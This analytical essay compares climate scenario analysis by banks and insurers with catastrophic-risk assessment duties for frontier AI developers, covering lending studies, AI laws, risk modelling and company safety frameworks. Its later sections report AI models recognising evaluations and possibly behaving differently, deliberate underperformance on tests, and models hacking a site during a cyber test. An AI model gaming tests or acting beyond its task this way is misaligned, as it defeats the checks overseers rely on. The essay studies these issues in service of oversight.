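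Aiello (2024), in *Climate supervisory shocks and bank lending*, used records of nearly all bank loans to Italian companies. Many of these companies borrow from several banks, so she could compare what the same company received from a large bank supervised by the ECB and from a smaller one supervised by the Bank of Italy. This largely rules out weaker demand from polluting companies as the explanation for any difference in lending.

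The large banks shifted credit toward less polluting companies after the ECB published its guide in November 2020, but not after it announced the stress test a year later. The whole shift came from banks that had already made public climate commitments. Aiello measured the reaction to the stress test's announcement, not to its results, and banks that had already adjusted to the guide may have had little left to do.

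**The ECB's test and the volume of credit.** The strongest evidence that the exercise is more than a compliance ritual comes from Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*. They found that banks in the ECB's 2022 test significantly reduced credit to high-emission industries compared with banks outside it, although the test had no consequences for capital and the ECB published no results for individual banks. The effect was strongest for smaller borrowers.

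But only the banks that performed best in the test made a significant cut. Gschossmann and colleagues infer that banks with better climate risk management act on what they know. Those banks may instead have decided to reduce such lending before the test and scored well for the same reason. Either way, the exercise did little to change lending at the banks that most needed to improve.

*Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Power's prediction, because it measures climate disclosure and lending in the same banks. It covers the 230 largest listed European banks from 2017 to 2022, 55 of which went through a British, French or European climate stress test. To measure disclosure, it checks each bank's reports for 35 items of climate information that the ECB expects.

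The tested banks added about 12 items, twice as many as the other banks. But among more than 66,000 companies, loans to the tested banks' borrowers did not, on average, change differently from loans to other borrowers. Both results are what we would expect if the exercise were a compliance ritual.

The average covers two groups of tested banks with different results. About half the banks accounted for all the extra disclosure, and their riskiest borrowers ended up with less long-term credit and invested less. At the other tested banks, long-term lending grew. The split between the groups was not random, so the banks that disclosed more might have changed their lending anyway. Bischof and colleagues also had to infer loans from companies' accounts, and their data end in 2022, the year the ECB published its results.

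De Bandt and colleagues looked at more than two million observations of new loans and found that, on average, the ECB's test made almost no difference to what banks charged carbon-intensive companies.

They then split this average into parts and found changes that cancelled out. Suppose a bank lends less to an existing steel customer that was paying a high rate, and charges a new cement customer extra. The first change lowers the average price of a carbon-intensive loan and the second raises it, so the average barely moves even though the bank has changed both decisions. Something like this seems to have happened. Tested banks moved new credit away from their more carbon-intensive existing customers. They also charged new customers about 0.1 percentage points more for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of extra carbon intensity.

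An average effect of zero can easily be split into positive and negative effects for different groups, so the part that holds up under other methods deserves the most weight. When de Bandt and colleagues accounted for the earlier French exercise, the shift among existing customers nearly disappeared. The higher prices for customers joining or leaving a bank remained, but were smaller.

A surcharge of 0.1 percentage points adds €1,000 a year to the interest on a €1 million loan. If a bank loses 40% of a loan when the borrower defaults, the surcharge covers the expected loss from a rise of 0.25 points in the yearly probability of default. The six American banks in the Federal Reserve's pilot estimated an average effect of 0.3 points on company loans. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the surcharge is more than symbolic.

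| Study | Tested banks | Compared with | Change in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | 9 French groups | Smaller French banks and foreign banks | More credit to high emitters, at higher rates |
| Aiello | Large Italian banks | Smaller Italian banks | Shift to cleaner companies after the guide, none after the test's announcement |
| Gschossmann and colleagues | Banks in the ECB's 2022 test | Banks outside the test | Less credit to high-emission industries, significant only at the best performers |
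| Bischof and colleagues | 55 European banks | 175 other European banks | None on average; less long-term credit for risky borrowers of the more open banks |
| de Bandt and colleagues | Banks in the ECB's 2022 test | Smaller euro-area banks | Average price unchanged; higher prices for new carbon-intensive customers |

Together, these results suggest that climate supervision affects lending, but they make it hard to credit the scenarios for the effect. De Bandt and colleagues found that the loss projections, by far the most demanding part of the ECB's test, added little to the change in lending at the banks that had to make them. Aiello found that banks responded to a guide that contained no loss estimate. Supervisors seem to have changed lending mainly by paying attention to the subject, and a much cheaper exercise might have had the same effect.

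All five studies also measure how banks treat companies with high emissions, and emissions are a poor guide to a lender's risk. If a bank dropped a creditworthy cement maker because its supervisor counts emissions, Power would call that colonisation. The studies can therefore refute the claim that the exercise has no effect on lending, but they can't show that it made any bank safer.

### Capital and underwriting

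Evidence of changes in capital is thinner. The best of it comes from Germany, where Schoenauer and Kuntz (2026) studied risk weights. A bank's required capital on a loan is

capital = amount lent × risk weight × required ratio.

If a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, raising the risk weight on a €10 million loan from 50% to 60% increases the capital required for that loan from €500,000 to €600,000. Schoenauer and Kuntz found that large and private German banks raised the risk weights on loans to carbon-intensive companies after October 2018, when the NGFS declared that climate risks are financial risks. Savings and cooperative banks did not, and they lent more to such companies.

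This is a real and costly decision, but it began before the French and ECB stress tests, so those tests can't have started it. The NGFS declaration may not have started it either, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its widely reported study of 1.5°C of warming in the same month, giving banks another reason to reconsider. The result also shows how lending can move to banks that are not adjusting, as Bischof and colleagues feared.

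ESG Post described some banks as holding capital against nature-related risks, which further suggests that some internal assessments have consequences. The evidence for insurers is mostly EIOPA's general remark about management actions, and none of the five lending studies covers underwriting. An insurer that stops selling flood cover in a valley after two bad years is reacting to its claims, and would probably have stopped without a scenario. Crediting the scenario would require a case in which the insurer withdrew, raised its prices or bought more reinsurance before the claims arrived.

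### Remedies that can add to the paperwork

Supervisors know that scenario analysis can become a compliance ritual. The PRA's final policy, *PS25/25* (2025), aims to have boards actively engaged and climate built into strategic decisions. The law firm Slaughter and May tells clients in *Climate risk under the clock* that scenario analysis "actually needs to inform business decision-making".

It is hard for a firm to prove that scenario analysis changes its decisions. The PRA proposed that firms document how their analysis informs their decisions, but this also adds to their paperwork. The consulting firm Milliman described the draft rules as a move away from basic processes and toward results, yet its checklist for complying with them ran to more than 100 items, according to Milliman's *Key Issues and implications from CP10/25* (2025). Consultancies have an interest in long checklists, but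 a firm with six months to find its gaps will be tempted to work down the list, and it can complete every item without changing its lending.

Proportionality, which means asking less of small or lightly exposed firms, reduces paperwork. The law firm CMS calls the final British framework "materially more detailed" but also proportionate. The EU's exemption for small and non-complex insurers also reduces paperwork, but a small insurer with all its customers in one river valley may need the exercise more than a large one with customers across Europe.

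A materiality test handles that case better in principle, because an insurer assesses its exposure before doing any modelling. But under the EU's new article, an insurer that finds its climate risk immaterial doesn't have to run scenarios, which gives it an incentive to reach that finding. EIOPA found that similar exposures produced different answers, which suggests the test is already a weak point. Supervisors could limit insurers' discretion by setting a few simple thresholds, such as the share of insured property on a mapped flood plain, which anyone can check and which don't require a damage function.

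The most promising remedy is to ask what decision followed the exercise, provided the supervisor looks for the answer in the bank's business and not in its report. An examiner could compare samples of mortgages that a bank granted on flood plains before and after the exercise, to see whether the rates, loan sizes or insurance conditions differ. This takes more work for the supervisor and less for the bank. It also means checking the risk itself, which Power thought inspectors tend to avoid, instead of the procedure.

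Asking banks what the exercise changed can backfire if supervisors treat "nothing" as a wrong answer. A bank that cut its lending in 2024 because of the NGFS's new damage estimate would have had a very good answer, but would have had to justify the cut a year later when the study behind the estimate was retracted. Ignoring unsound figures may be good judgement. Supervisors should accept a reasoned decision to change nothing, and press hardest for steps that make sense in all the scenarios, such as finding out which borrowers depend on insurance that may not last.

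### What would settle the matter

The disagreement is about whether firms that do the exercise end up with smaller losses than similar firms that don't. The EU's new duty will create a chance to test this, because insurers just too large or complex for the exemption should otherwise be much like those that just qualify. Both groups have to assess whether climate risk is material, so a difference in their losses would show what the scenarios add beyond paying attention to the risk. The bank studies could not clearly establish this.

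Supervisors could do better still by choosing at random which half of the eligible insurers do their first analysis in the first year of the cycle and which half in the third. Nobody could then attribute a difference between the two groups to better-run firms having volunteered to go early.

Losses would be a slow way to measure the exercise's effect. Suppose 100 insurers do the exercise and 100 don't, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of a severe flood in any year. Over five years, each group would have about 25 floods. If a flood seriously damages an insurer's capital 40% of the time without the exercise and 30% with it, the improvement would be valuable, but researchers would see about 10 bad cases in one group and 7 or 8 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Real floods also hit many insurers at once, which weakens the evidence further.

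Researchers could get an answer sooner by tracking exposures, which they can measure every year at every firm. Examples include the share of premiums from flood plains, the amount of reinsurance, and the number of mortgages without flood cover. Researchers would have to choose the measures in advance and tie them to likely losses, since a fall in lending to high emitters might only show that firms had learned what the supervisor counts. They would also have to follow the business that the tested firms gave up. If an exempt insurer covers the same houses at the same price, the exercise has changed one firm's decisions without reducing the overall risk.

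## Whether figures for catastrophic AI risk would be any sounder

Developers of the most advanced AI models now have legal duties, similar to those of banks and insurers, to assess catastrophic AI risk. This is the risk that an advanced AI system causes or enables mass casualties or comparable harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or run a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. An estimate of the probability of such an event would have most of the weaknesses of a climate loss figure. But developers can test parts of their estimate by experiment, whereas nobody can run experiments on the climate of 2050.

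### What the law asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most of these companies have chosen to comply through a voluntary code, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

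Under the code, a company identifies the systemic risks from its model and develops "appropriate" scenarios of how each might come about. It then tests the model, sets out the pathways to harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the results with "risk tiers" it defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

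The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. The code comes closer to requiring a number for timing. Each company has to estimate, for instance as a range of dates, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached, and explain its assumptions. EU officials have since worked with the companies on these forecasts to get a view of the whole sector, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

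In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The legal duties have applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

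California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting severe risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

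*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill prescribed no particular standards for what they disclose. That may change, because Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and in November he announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

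New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it closely with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, the power to write detailed rules. Illinois has passed its own law, described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

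| | Main duties apply to | What developers must produce | Is a numerical probability of harm required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Risk scenarios, estimates of probability and severity, forecasts of when models will reach the next tier | No, words are enough | Voluntary way to meet duties that are in force and enforceable |
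| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A published framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risk assessments | No | In force since January 2026, with stricter rules in preparation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | A published framework, disclosures, incident reports | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

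So none of the three requires the figure that critics would attack. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* nonetheless calls the EU's demand for an estimate of probability and severity a major advance on what companies had been doing. That demand does force a company to commit to a judgement. But words avoid false precision partly by hiding how large the uncertainty is. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten to one company and one in ten thousand to another, and a regulator who reads the same word in both reports would not know that the companies disagree.

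### Why the precision objection carries over

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a yearly probability, and experts disagree about the risk. An estimate also has to cover a long chain of causes. For an attack with a biological weapon, it must cover how many people would try, whether the model's safeguards would stop them, whether they would need the model's help to succeed in the laboratory, and how far the harm would spread. Much of this depends on what people decide to do, just as a climate transition scenario depends on what governments decide.

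Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case against estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something similarly final. An insurer can estimate a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physical theory. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that neither method works for extinction caused by AI, which leaves personal judgement. They describe the result as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

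They support this with a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. The experts' 75th-percentile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate.

It is also hard to find out which forecasters are right, and one who is wrong by a factor of ten could keep a good reputation for life. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. A century without a catastrophe would raise the odds that the second is right rather than the first by a factor of only about 2.5, since (0.999 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5.

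Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenarios rather than replace them. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next year or two. Someone who says that a model has a 70% chance of passing a given test by June will soon be right or wrong, and after fifty such forecasts their record is evidence of how accurate they are. The defence is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because a person can be very good at predicting test scores and have no special insight into how armies and governments would react to a crisis.

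Another reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. That seems right, and it reveals a bias in the rule that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. The rule excludes any precaution that would be justified at a risk of 5% but not at a negligible one, so in practice a low estimate is enough to block a policy, even when other estimates are much higher. A bank that leaves climate out of its models makes a similar choice implicitly, by treating the risk as negligible.

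The essay is also about extinction, while California's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries. Terrorists and criminals have caused harm on that scale many times without AI, so an analyst can start from records of earlier attacks and estimate how much the model adds to the risk. The analyst would still have to guess that increase without any records of it, but would not have to guess the whole risk.

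### Attempts to put a number on it

Cappelen and colleagues take on the larger question in *AI Survival Stories*. They set out four ways in which humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful because of some scientific barrier, people ban the research that would make it so, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

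probability of destruction = product of the four chances of failure,

where each chance assumes that the earlier stories have already failed. Somebody who puts every chance at 50% gets about 6%. At 90% the answer is 66%, and at 10% it is 0.01%. The framework helps two people find out which story they disagree about. It doesn't bring their answers any closer together, and a reader who sees only the "6%" learns very little.

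More modest attempts deal with one type of harm at a time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes six steps. The analyst writes a scenario, splits it into quantities, and estimates the risk without AI. The analyst then chooses indicators of a model's ability, such as its scores on standard tests, estimates how each quantity changes as the scores rise, and combines these estimates into an overall risk.

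Its companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the procedure to nine types of cyberattack. For each type, it estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. It divides the attack into stages, such as gaining access to a network and then moving through it. Experts supplied estimates in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. Language models instructed to act as experts supplied further estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of results.

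This approach is more careful than most of the climate exercises. It carries the uncertainty in each quantity through to the final estimate, and the cyber model reports how much each quantity contributes to the total uncertainty. The cyber model also starts from a baseline without AI, for which there is evidence because cyberattacks are common and victims' losses leave traces.

The weak point is the step from a test score to an attacker's chance of success. The paper uses scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, and somebody has to judge how much a higher score helps a criminal gang. That judgement has the same role as the damage function in a climate scenario. If the experts overrate the tests, all nine results will be too high, however many random draws the computer makes. The simulated experts are little protection against this, because they learned from much the same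 published material that the human experts read.

### Four uncertain factors

Uncertainty grows when an estimate combines several uncertain parts. In an invented example, a developer wants to estimate how often its model will make the difference in an attack that kills more than 50 people. It multiplies four factors, and is 90% sure that each lies between a tenth of its central value and ten times that value.

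| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People a year who seriously try to use the model for such an attack | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past its safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those who then make a working weapon because of its help | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Share of those weapons that kill more than 50 people | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |

The central values give 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 attacks a year, or one in 1,000 years.

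To find the range, assume that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve and it is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Counted in powers of ten, each factor is then uncertain by 1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they combine as

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2,

so the product is uncertain by two powers of ten, or 100 times either way. The developer can be 90% sure only that the rate lies between one attack in 100,000 years and one in 10 years. Independence is a generous assumption here, as it was for the invented bank's climate losses. A more capable model would probably attract more attackers and also help each of them more.

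If a regulator allowed no more than one such attack in 10,000 years, the developer's central estimate would be ten times the limit, but there would still be about a one in five chance that the true rate was below it. If the limit were one in 100 years, the central estimate would be well below it, with the same chance that the true rate was too high. To be 95% sure of meeting the stricter limit, the developer would need a central estimate of one attack in a million years.

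The developer's choice of best estimate also matters. The average of the distribution is more than 40 times the central value because a few very high possibilities pull it up. A developer could therefore honestly report the same beliefs as one attack in 1,000 years or one in roughly 20 to 25 years. A regulator who wrote a numerical limit into law would have to specify whether it applied to the average or the central value, and that choice would decide many cases.

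The same arithmetic is more useful for planning research. The next table shows how the overall range changes if the developer can measure some of the factors to within a factor of two either way.

| Factors measured to within two times | Uncertainty in the product, either way |
|---|---|
| None | 100 times |
| One | 57 times |
| Two | 30 times |
| Three | 13 times |
| All four | 4 times |

Measuring one factor well would still leave most of the uncertainty in the total. Since the four factors are equally uncertain, measuring any one of them would reduce that uncertainty by the same amount, so the developer should begin with the one that is cheapest to measure. Safeguards are a likely candidate, because the developer can pay people to try to break them.

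When the factors are not equally uncertain, the developer should usually start by narrowing the most uncertain one. If the developer knew the number of attackers only to within a factor of 100 and the other three factors to within a factor of ten, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 440 in either direction. Narrowing the number of attackers to within a factor of ten would reduce that to 100, while measuring one of the other factors perfectly would reduce it only to about 280.

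As with the bank's loans to steel and software companies, uncertainty affects comparisons less than totals. If a new safeguard cuts the share of people who get through from 1% to 0.1%, and nothing else changes, the risk falls by nine-tenths, whether it started at once in 10 years or once in 100,000. A developer can use that to choose between two safeguards, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough for release.

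### What an experiment can and cannot measure

A developer doesn't have to guess all four factors, because researchers can measure some of the model's effect directly. To find out whether a chatbot helps amateurs in a laboratory, they can give it to a randomly chosen half and compare the two groups. Economists who estimate a damage function have to rely on past weather and growth instead.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Some of the 153 participants could use LLMs, and the rest had only the internet. All attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with LLMs and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically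 significant.

The result is reassuring, but those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with a model cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The individual tasks are more informative because many more people completed them. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

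That range is roughly a factor of two either way, much narrower than the factor of ten in the invented example. But it only partly constrains the third factor, because the trial measured how much a model changes a novice's chances at stand-in tasks, not how often a determined attacker would end up with a weapon. The participants also had supervision, equipment and no reason to hide.

Computer-based tests gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code. Access to LLMs raised their accuracy from around 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The only exception was a set of long virology questions, on which novices with and without LLMs scored about the same.

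The two studies are compatible, because someone can know what to do in a laboratory and still lack the skill to do it. But a developer with only the computer tests would probably have greatly overestimated its model's effect. A second experiment can expose that sort of mistake within months.

The results go out of date quickly, however. The models in the laboratory trial were at least six months old when the results appeared in February 2026, and by December developers had released several newer generations. Nobody has measured how fast the benefit to novices is growing. If, hypothetically, it grew by 50% every six months, the estimate of 1.4 would pass the top of the trial's range after about nine months. A developer who cited the trial in December 2026 as evidence that its latest model is safe would be relying on a measurement of older models.

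If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, the finding remains useful for later models, because a more capable successor with the same safeguards will very likely help them too. A finding of little help may not hold for the successor, so the trial has to be repeated for each new generation, and a laboratory trial takes months. Developers could run the quick computer tests on every model and use an occasional laboratory trial to learn how well those tests predict real work.

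Experiments also cannot measure much of the chain of events leading to a catastrophe, such as how many people will attempt an attack next year. Risks from the model's own conduct are hard to test too, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Samwald and colleagues allow for this in the EU code by counting deliberate under-performance in a test as a form of deception.

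The short horizon helps even where no experiment is possible. Under the EU code, companies describe their plans for developing a model over the next six months. At least once a year, they also review whether their framework still suits the models they expect to have in the next twelve months. If a company forecasts that it will reach its next risk tier in the second half of 2027, the regulator will know by January 2028 whether the forecast was right. After a few rounds, regulators could see which companies are usually surprised by their own models and ask them for a larger safety margin.

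### A number, a threshold or a story

A capability threshold avoids most of the arithmetic, including any guess at the number of attackers. The developer states in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, such as doubling novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks, and then tests the model for them. The test gives a result before release, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat it. The EU code relies mainly on such thresholds and requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

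Someone still has to decide where to set the threshold. Doubling novices' success rate is alarming if thousands of people are trying to build weapons, and much less so if nobody is. A developer that sets its threshold at a twofold increase makes an unstated judgement about the other factors, just as a supervisor who sets a capital buffer for coal loans makes one about losses. If one developer chooses a twofold threshold and another chooses tenfold, they may have different evidence, or they may only be willing to accept different levels of risk.

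Inconsistent testing adds to the uncertainty. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A developer's test can also miss some of what its model can do, so a model may stay under the threshold only because the test was poor. These faults are serious but easier to fix than a wrong guess about the number of attackers. A regulator can prescribe a common test and have an independent laboratory run it, but no comparable test exists for the probability of a catastrophe.

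A narrative scenario can include events that no test covers, such as an employee stealing the model, or an attack during a pandemic when hospitals are already full. It may also reveal a danger that nobody had thought to measure, and a developer needs scenarios to know which capabilities deserve a threshold. But a scenario does not show how likely it is, and a developer can write a mild one as easily as a bank can.

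The order of work in the EU code suits these strengths. The scenario comes first and identifies the steps that lead to harm. Tests and thresholds then cover the measurable steps. Numbers are most useful after that, for comparing safeguards and deciding what to study next, and they should come with their ranges. In the invented example, a developer that followed this order still could not say whether the true rate was one attack in 10 years or one in 100,000 years. But it would know that it had not yet tested its safeguards properly, and it could test them before releasing the model.

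## Whether AI scenario duties would become ritual or overreach

A developer that finds a gap in its safeguards still has to decide to delay the release, and it may lose customers if it does. If it would release the model on schedule whatever it found in its scenarios and tests, the duty to carry them out is a ritual. The danger of this is greater than in banking, because AI developers write their own safety frameworks and judge themselves whether they have met them.

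AI developers also have less reason than insurers to look hard for bad news. An insurer that underestimates its flood claims loses its own money, so it has some reason to get the answer right even if no supervisor reads the report. A developer earns the revenue from a new model, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the frameworks' measures are voluntary, and companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

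*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not promising what a competitor already promises. The grades cover only published promises, and a company may do more or less in practice.

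The frameworks' wording matters more than their scores, because most say that the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and leave the final decision to its executives. Several also measure risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold, for example, applied only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous.

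Some promises have also become harder to check. Google DeepMind once defined one threshold as substantially speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the number and the dates. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments.

California's law could encourage this. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of making a firm commitment. The law can't explain xAI's change, which came a month before the governor signed it, but companies will tend to promise less if a regulator enforces only what they promise. The EU code reduces the problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

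Outside audits don't necessarily help. Anthropic had promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is close to the kind of audit Power criticised.

### Whether a framework has changed a release

The clearest case of a framework affecting a decision comes from OpenAI. In August 2026, the company tested an upcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out that it had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

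The result is surprising because *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) had argued that the framework let the chief executive release dangerous models. The result is still consistent with that argument, because OpenAI followed the framework on this occasion but may not have been bound to.

Besides the framework, OpenAI was under pressure from an incident shortly before, in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the hack and the Astra results as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. Several safety experts thought the company was already late. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (Fortune, 2026), they said the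 hack appeared to show models at the "critical" level, where OpenAI had pledged to pause development.

The slowdown lasted a few months at most, since by 17 November Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, was ranking a released version called GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework within two weeks of invoking it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company may learn from the first serious use of a rule that the rule is badly drafted or expensive to follow, and outsiders can't easily tell which led to a revision.

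Anthropic made the more dramatic decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so the company offered it only to partners that maintain important software. But in a footnote to the system card, its report on the model's tests, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

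Testing therefore changed a release, which counts against the claim that it would become a ritual. But the framework didn't require the change, so less cautious managers could have released the same model without breaking the policy. Anthropic later made a more capable model, Fable 5, generally available with safeguards, and reserved a version without some of those safeguards for trusted partners.

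Two months before it withheld the model, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, published extensive reasons for its change. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a pause was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer that sets and revises its own thresholds and then reports on its own models needs an outside check, even though a new threshold may well be better than the old one.

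METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on what Anthropic had written, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find a weak argument but not a test result that the developer left out. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

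Some complaints about compliance concern timing rather than the risk itself. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company missed its own deadline because partners had the model well before the announcement on 7 April. Whether it did depends on whether giving the model to partners counts as "public deployment". Deadlines matter, but Anthropic could have met this one and still misjudged the model's risks.

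These cases resemble the evidence on banks, where the firms that already managed climate risk best were the ones that changed their lending. Frameworks seem to influence companies whose managers are already worried. There is much less evidence about legally required reports. OpenAI attributed the Astra delay to its own framework, and the EU had gained its power to impose fines only five days before Axios reported the delay.

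Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators, with a harm threshold much like California's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers even worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. Keeping separate documents could mean that the legal paperwork has little bearing on the company's real decisions, although Anthropic says it tested its later models under both. As with banks, a regulator could check for this by asking which decisions the work had changed.

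### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may detect a test and behave differently because of it, whereas surveying a flood plain doesn't change its risk of flooding. A developer could therefore carry out every test honestly and still get a misleading result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes part of the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

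The 96% doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. It also doesn't show how well the model can distinguish tests from real work, because every run was a test. Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would be right only 52% of the time. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, its suspicion would be right 95% of the time, and it could behave well only when it suspected a test.

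The possible error is large. If s is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, then

measured rate of bad behaviour = s × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − s) × rate when it doesn't.

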